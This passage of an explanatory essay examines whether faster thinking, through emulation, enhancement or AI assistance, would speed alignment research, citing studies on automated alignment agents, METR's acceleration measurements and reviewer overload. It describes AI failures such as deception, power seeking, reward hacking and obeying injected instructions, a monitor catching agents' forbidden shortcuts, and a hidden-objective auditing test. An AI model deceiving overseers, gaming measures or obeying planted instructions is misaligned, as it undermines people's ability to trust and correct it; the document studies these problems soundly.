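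The first emulation may not be a researcher. Schons expects scientists to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human mind instead of a particular person's. Such a mind would have no training in alignment, and it could not acquire any without the ability to form new memories. Copying one person is harder. A review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* concludes that the accuracy of an individual's "digital twin" depends on how much of the living brain scientists can measure, as well as on computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so most of the simulation's settings would have to come from dead tissue.

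### Drugs, sleep and implants

Living researchers are available now, so enhancing them avoids most of these delays, but the known methods hardly affect the speed of thought. Some let people work longer, which still increases how much thinking they do in a year. If a researcher can concentrate for ten hours a day instead of eight, and the extra hours are as good as the rest, she gets 25% more done and finishes a ten-year chain of thought in eight years.

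Stimulants can make people slower. In a 2017 trial, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), caffeine or a placebo before timed games against a computer. All three drugs made the players think longer about their moves, so they lost more games on time and their overall results did not improve. When Franke's team left out the games lost on time, players on modafinil and methylphenidate scored better than those on the placebo. Researchers who don't have to decide against a clock might therefore benefit from these drugs, even if they think more slowly.

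In a less encouraging 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit, a puzzle that quickly becomes hard as the number of items grows. On modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, people worked for longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less systematically and found the best answer no more often than without the drugs. Puzzles that last a few minutes are very different from research, and no trial has followed scientists on stimulants for years to see what they discover.

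Stimulants help more reliably when people are tired, which suggests that many researchers would gain more from sleep. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted people to four or six hours in bed for two weeks. The participants' attention and memory became as poor as after one or two nights without sleep, and they mostly failed to notice how impaired they were. Enough sleep prevents this loss, but there is no evidence that it makes a well-rested person think faster than normal.

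A few people seem to need less sleep. In 2009, scientists described a mother and daughter with a rare mutation who slept a little over six hours a night. No drug safely has the same effect, but one that did would add almost two waking hours to each day, or about 11%.

Brain-computer interfaces have restored abilities that people had lost. Neuralink's implant records from 1,024 electrodes in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that three paralysed people had used it for a total of more than 4,900 hours and could control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. In 2023, another research implant let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

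A faster connection to a computer would help a healthy researcher only if she thinks faster than she can type or talk. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that people usually don't. They estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube from memory. If they are right, the limit is mostly in the brain, and an implant that only reads the brain's output wouldn't raise it. An implant that did some of the thinking might, but nobody has built one. Implant trials so far involve patients with a strong medical reason to accept brain surgery.

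### Changing the genes

Genetic enhancement aims at better thinking. People who score higher on intelligence tests also react somewhat faster on average, but by far less than a factor of 5.

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can choose among embryos by genetic score. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Companies that sell such tests have since claimed larger gains. Repeating the selection over many generations of cells in a laboratory could in theory produce much larger gains, but it would require growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody can yet do.

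Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. A proposal published online in 2023 suggests changing hundreds of genetic variants in the brain cells of living people. Each variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, and many may act mainly while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would do little. Getting the editing tools into brain cells would also be difficult. In 2025, doctors reported treating a baby with an editor made to correct a single mutation in his liver cells, but the liver is much easier to reach. Learning to edit hundreds of variants safely in billions of neurons would take years of animal studies and then human trials before anyone knew whether it made people better at research.

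Embryo selection is available today, but a child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would not be old enough to start a doctorate until about 2050, shortly after Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation.

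## How much has AI assistance sped up alignment research so far?

Emulated and genetically enhanced researchers are probably decades away, but alignment researchers already use AI systems every day. These systems write text and code far faster than any person, but the measured gains in research speed are much smaller. Most of the measurements cover programming or AI development in general rather than alignment research specifically.

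### How fast does an AI system think?

Comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses is a poor way to judge how fast a mind thinks, as is Bostrom's comparison of digital components with neurons. An AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire at most 100 times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that, for language models, one tick is far too short for any useful calculation. The basic operation of a neural network is multiplying two tables of numbers, which takes an A100 chip at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

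A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the time per token determines how fast the model can follow a single line of thought. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 multiplications in a row for each token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

This allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many other users in the same 20 milliseconds, but that adds lines of thought without making any of them faster.

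Newer hardware has raised the limit on how fast models can generate text. In November 2024, Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, reported running Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the biggest open models, at 969 tokens a second. Smaller models are usually faster because they have fewer layers, but they give worse answers.

How much faster a model is than a person depends on what the person is doing. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, so a model that writes 150 to 300 tokens a second is 50 to 100 times as fast as speech. This sort of comparison is the basis for some estimates that AI thinks 50 to 100 times as fast as people. A slower model, at 50 tokens a second, writes perhaps 20 words a second, which is 20 times as fast as a quick typist but only about five times as fast as most people read.

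For research, the useful comparison is how long a model and a researcher take to solve the same problem equally well. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second takes 33 minutes to reach an answer. Its speed factor on that problem is about 14 if a researcher would have needed an eight-hour day, and about 1 if she would have needed half an hour. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more time than the best human players to play as well as them, even though those computers did arithmetic millions of times faster than any grandmaster.

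### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The most direct measurement of AI doing alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which teams of AI agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

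| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
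| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five other agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the others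 to build on.

A separate evaluator did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. On each of three to five tests, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the test results using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

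The agents raised the scores for all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also helped on a test that Chen and colleagues had kept secret from the agents. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour when another AI tried to provoke it in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the scores cover only the ten failures.

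For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human proposal.

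The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. Each researcher cost up to $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

### Fast thinking or many attempts?

The agents' advantage came partly from trying more methods. For each failure, their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, whereas humans made only about four proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.

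If five agents use all 48 hours, they spend 240 agent-hours on 150 methods, or about 1.6 hours on each, including writing the code and half an hour of training. A human proposal took up to eight hours without any coding or testing, so the agents probably completed each attempt at least five times as fast as a person. But at this pace, they would have tested about 20 methods in the 6.4 hours they took to beat the best of about four untested human proposals. A typical idea from an agent could therefore still be worse than a typical idea from a researcher.

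The agents could also learn from each result, which the researchers could not. In trial runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of the number of agents, someone would have to run one agent for five times as long as a team of five, and let human researchers revise their ideas after seeing how they scored.

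Adding more agents might not help much, because the agents tended to have the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, taken from the best-known research on the problem. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human proposals, but these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Faster thinking would also help only up to a point. Each attempt takes 1.6 hours, including half an hour of training, so if the agents thought and wrote code instantly, the search would go about three times as fast.

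All ten failures have public tests, so the agents always had a score to improve. They would have no such score for a new failure that nobody had noticed or worked out how to measure. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each test for them would take days. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

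### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures cover far more kinds of research, but they mainly measure how much of the work AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (no human involved). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises.

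Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic compiled the index behind these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky.

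The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure the speedup. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time. The index also covers all AI research, and safety is a small part of that. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, although safety research may need more human time and less computing than training new models does.

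In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents needed human intervention in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

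Anthropic and OpenAI produced all of these figures about their own products. Both companies have an incentive to appear ahead, and perhaps also to appear in control.

### An outside measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the first measurement by an outside organization, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff.

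Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's index of benchmark scores, the pace had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling. It later estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic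 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, who told METR that fully autonomous work still contributed little.

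Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

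Staff gave much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. In October, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the October polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's surveys and recommended a larger sample, different wording and more finely graded answers.

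Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would speed up by much less. By Amdahl's law, AI that made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged would double the overall pace. Some of the rest is checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, much as it did at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

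None of these figures measures how much AI has sped up alignment research. METR's estimate is of how quickly models gain capabilities, and Anthropic could double that pace without learning anything new about how to make models safe. Alignment researchers use the same tools and might gain as much, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing data don't show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

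### Measuring the time instead of asking

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks, most of which they expected to finish within an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

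METR has since tried several other ways to measure the effect:

| Measurement | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, February to June 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time per task (2% to 39% more) |
| Trial from August 2025 | 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| Trial from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
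| Analysis of work records, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks done with AI |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 times as fast, for 1.4 to 2 times as much value |

The ranges for both groups in the second trial include zero effect. They probably also understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who relied on AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks developers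 were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. But no reanalysis can estimate the effect on tasks that were never in the trial.

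The work records have the opposite bias, since they cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI. METR (2026) treats the resulting speedup of 1.5 to 13 times as a loose upper limit on the true gain. A person who uses AI for a task that would have taken ten hours by hand might never have done it otherwise.

METR (2026) tried to correct for this by asking survey respondents about value as well as speed. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data in ten minutes instead of two days has finished the task much faster, but her project may be hardly any further along. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of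 two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be true, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on the survey's exact figures.

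These results are most relevant to the programming that alignment experiments require. The developers in the first trial knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add. Alignment researchers testing an idea often write small, throwaway programs from scratch. AI may help more with those, though no published trial has measured this.

### Which stages have become faster?

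The best evidence of a speed-up is for work with a clear specification and a quick test. On known failures, agents can now search the literature, write the code, train a small model and try again within a couple of hours, though the training runs take as long as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

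Deciding what to try next may be getting faster too. Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with those people had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing a step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

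Judging what the results mean is still mostly human work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents run the experiments and people interpret them. People have to decide whether a method that improved a score also made the model safer, whether the tests covered enough situations, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Faster experiments give them more results to judge. Agents running the experiments also have to use judgement. For example, an agent looking for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a suspicious conversation.

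No published measurement covers conceptual work, such as defining a goal better or showing that a whole approach to alignment is based on a mistake. The nearest evidence comes from two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in which agents did the engineering for open-ended AI research but the original researchers rejected both results. Chen and colleagues' agents invented new training methods, but the ten failures and the tests for them already existed.

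A speedup in conceptual work would be difficult to measure, because there is no score to improve and people may need years to recognize that a new concept is the right one. Theorists can save some time by using AI to find papers, check algebra and look for counterexamples. It is unknown whether AI shortens the thinking itself, so nobody can yet say how long one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take with AI assistance.

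## Does working faster make serious misjudgement more likely?

A researcher who does 25 years of theoretical work in six months may still reach the wrong theory. A wrong theory of how to make advanced AI safe could be worse than none, because a company might rely on it. Whether speed makes such a mistake more likely depends on what has sped up.

Suppose a researcher is checking an argument that contains a flaw. If she is an emulation running at s = 10, she has the same thoughts as she would at normal speed, but in a tenth of the clock time, so she is just as likely to miss the flaw. If she thinks at normal speed but gives the argument one hour instead of the ten it needs, she skips steps and is more likely to miss it. And if her fast colleagues send her ten times as many arguments, she has to hurry or leave most of them unread.

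A standard model from psychology shows why running faster and deciding sooner have different effects. In Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model (1978), a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence and stops once it favours one answer strongly enough. If she stops when the odds reach R to 1, the probability that she is wrong is

1 / (1 + R)

How fast evidence comes in doesn't change how often someone is wrong, provided she waits for the same odds before deciding. If she waits for odds of 19 to 1, she is wrong 5% of the time, whether that takes an hour or a minute. If she can't collect evidence any faster, she can save time only by settling for less of it. Stopping at 4.4 to 1 takes about 35% as long on average, but she is then wrong about 19% of the time.

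A faster mind with the same accuracy makes more mistakes per calendar year because it makes more decisions. If a laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious misjudgement in each subjective year, its chance of at least one in three calendar years is 3% at s = 1 and 78% at s = 50. At s = 50 it also does 150 years of work in that time, and has fifty times as much thinking time to notice a mistake before anyone acts on it. The extra mistakes are dangerous mainly if people outside the laboratory use its results as quickly as they arrive.

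### What hurrying does to judgement

Experiments mostly confirm that people judge worse when they have less time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer to look for blunders in grandmasters' chess games, and found more and larger ones in rapid games than in slow ones. In a 2016 experiment, Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues asked doctors in training to diagnose written cases, and told some of them they were behind schedule. Those doctors spent 96 seconds on a case and had an average accuracy score of 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the others.

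Hurried people also rely more on what they already believe. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes (2005) asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. With only ten seconds per argument, people paid less attention to the logic and more to whether the conclusion was believable. A hurried alignment researcher might accept a weak safety argument for the same reason, especially if she hopes the conclusion is true.

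Extra time does not always help, though. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some doctors in training to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) asked people for an immediate answer to reasoning problems, then let them reconsider. Most people who ended up with the right answer had given it at once, and those who started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

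These tasks take at most a few hours, so they are only a rough guide to research that takes years. They do suggest that a higher speed factor could reduce one kind of error, deciding on too little evidence. With three calendar years left, a researcher at s = 1 may have to settle for odds of 4.4 to 1, while at s = 10 she has thirty subjective years and can wait for better evidence.

### Reviewers at normal speed

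A reviewer who thinks at normal speed gets no such relief. Suppose a laboratory produces one long paper a month and she spends 20 hours checking it. If its researchers start thinking ten times as fast, she receives ten papers a month. She can spend two hours on each, check one properly and skip the other nine, or check one and queue the rest, which leaves a backlog of 108 papers after a year. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer only doubled, and the firm responded by leaving much of the reviewing to AI.

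Reliable work can make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose AI researchers are nearly always right may similarly get used to approving what they send her. She may not notice the change, since the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was making them faster or slower.

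### Would a century of research be enough?

The strongest objection to speeding up researchers is that they may not be accurate enough to begin with, even if working faster makes them no less accurate. This objection appears in the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. One commenter thought that ordinary alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that they would choose a "plausible-sounding non-solution" that would kill everyone at the end of the hundred years. If the second commenter is right, a laboratory of emulations running at s = 50 would reach the same disaster in two years.

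Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has written that he no longer expects civilization as it stands to solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. He thinks people would have to become more intelligent first. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares agrees with him that humanity should not attempt the technical problem at its present level of ability. They would prefer to enhance human minds, for example through uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people this produced. On this view, an emulation's speed would matter less than the chance to make it more intelligent.

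In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that people today could probably build an aligned AI if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. By then, people would have not only thought about the ideas but also used them and discarded the ones that failed. Two years at s = 50 would provide a hundred years of thinking, but only two years in which to try the ideas.

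Soares has likewise described alignment as a fairly normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He thinks the unusual difficulty is that people probably have to master it before they have much experience with the systems it is about.

Other commenters doubted that a century would end so badly. One asked why anyone would have to build advanced AI after the hundred years. Researchers who weren't confident in their best idea could recommend waiting, though this would help only if every company and government followed the advice. The same commenter asked whether the pessimist already knew that most approaches would fail. If so, it would be odd for a whole field to miss this after a hundred more years of thought. The pessimist could answer that being right isn't enough if the field can't settle who is right, and alignment researchers have already disagreed about basic questions for two decades.

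The outcome might also depend on who does the research. Another commenter wondered whether the forecast applied to the most careful tenth of alignment researchers, or to many copies of one very careful person. The field's record so far is weak evidence of what a century of research would produce. In the debate over MIRI's strategy, one critic estimated that only 10 to 20 people, many with similar backgrounds, had ever developed an original approach to the problem.

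Both sides are guessing, because nobody has seen a field spend a hundred years on a problem like this without being able to test its answers. They disagree mostly about how often everyone who examined a wrong solution would fail to notice that it was wrong.

### Why extra thought may not correct an error

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction g of all the proposals for making advanced AI safe would really work. Reviewers approve every good proposal, but they also approve a fraction b of the bad ones. The share of approved proposals that would work is

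g / (g + (1 − g) × b)

If one proposal in a thousand would work, invented values of b give these results:

| How the field checks proposals | Bad proposals approved (b) | Approved proposals that would work |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 1% | 9% |
| Two reviews, where half of the bad proposals that pass one also pass the other | 0.5% | 17% |
| Two independent reviews | 0.01% | 91% |
| A nearly infallible test | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

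The calculated chance that an approved proposal is wrong does not depend on speed. With a single review, a laboratory at s = 50 finds a proposal it approves fifty times sooner than an ordinary laboratory does, but the proposal still has a 91% chance of being wrong. More thought helps if it leads to another check that can catch errors the last one missed.

The case for enhancing intelligence first is that smarter researchers might have better ideas, which would raise g, or be harder to fool, which would lower b. But politicians and company executives of ordinary ability would be in the same position as the overloaded reviewer, because they would still have to decide whether to trust those researchers.

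The search for the ether shows that a whole field can share a mistake. Physicists in the late nineteenth century assumed that light needed a medium to travel through, and spent decades looking for one. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether and found no sign of it. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré later worked out many of the ideas behind special relativity, but neither gave up the ether, even after Einstein published the theory in 1905. If nobody had been able to do the experiment, thinking faster might mainly have produced more elaborate theories of the ether.

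### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a nearly infallible test. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A human referee who needed a week for each manuscript would take almost 14 years to read all 722.

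Once a computer has verified a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. Without a formal proof, even experts can disagree about a result for years. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1991, and Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998. Simpson had not found the mistake in the proof, and Voevodsky did not accept that there was one until 2013. By then, he had become a leading advocate of checking mathematics by computer.

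Some alignment research can be checked in a similar way. A computer can verify a proof about the rules of a debate between AI systems, and Chen and colleagues could score their agents' training methods on tests the agents had never seen. But the claims that matter most concern systems that don't exist yet. For example, no one can yet test whether a training method will stop an AI more capable than any human from deceiving its developers, and no agreed definition of deception is exact enough for a proof. A theorem could show that the method works under certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions will be true of the AI a company eventually builds.

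In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions that no computer could grade. The questions came from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the original authors rejected the agents' results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, the agents did well on the part where a program either runs or fails, and poorly on the part that required an expert's judgement. These experts had already worked on the same questions. A fast AI researcher with a new idea in alignment theory might have no such judge, because nobody else would have spent long on the question.

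### Long thought in isolation

Fast thinkers would also have trouble staying in touch with their critics. At s = 50, a researcher who emails an outside colleague and gets a reply a week later has waited almost a subjective year. In a live conversation, each of the colleague's words would take about 20 subjective seconds. The researcher would naturally spend most of her time talking to people who run at her own speed.

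*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a small group working in secret probably couldn't solve alignment, because the problem is too hard for a few people on their own. A group that cuts itself off by thinking fast would be in much the same position, even if it published everything.

A closed group's ability to correct itself seems to depend on the kind of question. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. A student who sees the answer can usually show the others why it is right. But when David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had small groups of liberals and small groups of conservatives in Colorado discuss political questions, most groups ended up with more extreme views and less internal disagreement.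 Alignment theory includes some questions whose answers can be demonstrated and others whose answers can't. On the second kind, a century of discussion among like-minded people could make them very confident in wrong answers.

Emulated researchers might be unusually like-minded from the start. Davidad's scan would kill the volunteer, and one commenter on his plan thought anyone who agreed to it would be deeply atypical and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others replied that sane people have always volunteered for deadly missions, and that researchers who were already dying might accept. Even so, the laboratory would have to choose from the few people who were both willing and good at alignment research. AIs copied from a single model to do this research would be even more alike, and would share its errors.

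Their values could change too. Three calendar years at s = 50 is 150 subjective years, longer than anyone has lived. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one worry is that a copy running faster than its original would quickly diverge from it. The reply is that people usually endorse the ways their values change. This is more reassuring to the emulation than to the people relying on her work, because she would be judging the change by her new values.

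She might not see it coming, either. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that people of every age expected to change much less over the next decade than slightly older people said they had changed over the last one. A volunteer who promises to stay the same for 150 years is probably making a similar mistake.

Outsiders might notice a serious problem before she did. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that people know roughly what it looks like when something is seriously wrong with a human mind, and know less about what it looks like in an AI. But at s = 50, monthly interviews would be about four subjective years apart. A commenter also argued that an emulation would need a convincing simulated body and an interesting world to stay sane.

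The most alarming scenarios involve far more time. A commenter on MIRI's update feared that even the nicest person could accidentally wipe out humanity if made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years. Another replied that such a capable mind should also be much better at avoiding accidents, and suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them all slowly. A research programme of 150 subjective years would leave less time for things to go wrong, but anyone planning to keep the emulations running afterwards would have to consider the longer-term risk.

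### Spending the extra time on checking

Fast researchers could use some of their subjective time to check results instead of producing new ones. If three calendar years remained before the deadline, a group thinking ten times faster than normal would have thirty subjective years, and could spend ten developing a theory and twenty looking for flaws in it. Researchers at normal speed would not have time to do this.

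A laboratory could also pay for several emulations that check one another's work. Suppose it can afford either one emulation at s = 100 or four at s = 25. With λ at 0.55, the four progress about 54 times as fast as one ordinary person, compared with 100 times for the single emulation. That is a large loss, but four different people can criticise one another's arguments as fast as they make them, which protects against misjudgement much better than four copies of the same person would. For alignment theory, where b is probably high, the slower team may be the better purchase.

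Repeating earlier work catches errors that reviewers miss. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 published psychology studies, all of which had passed peer review. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repetitions. Fast AI researchers could plan and analyse such repetitions in less time, even if the experiments still took as long as before.

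Where no test exists, researchers can sometimes make one by hiding an answer and checking whether their method finds it. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* describes Sandberg's idea for a "neural pretty printer". A team would take an artificial network whose workings it knew, produce fake scans that made it look like brain tissue, and see whether the scanning method could recover the original network. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a comparable test in alignment, training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Tests like these measure b directly, but only for the flaws that someone thought to plant, and a method that finds those could still miss others.

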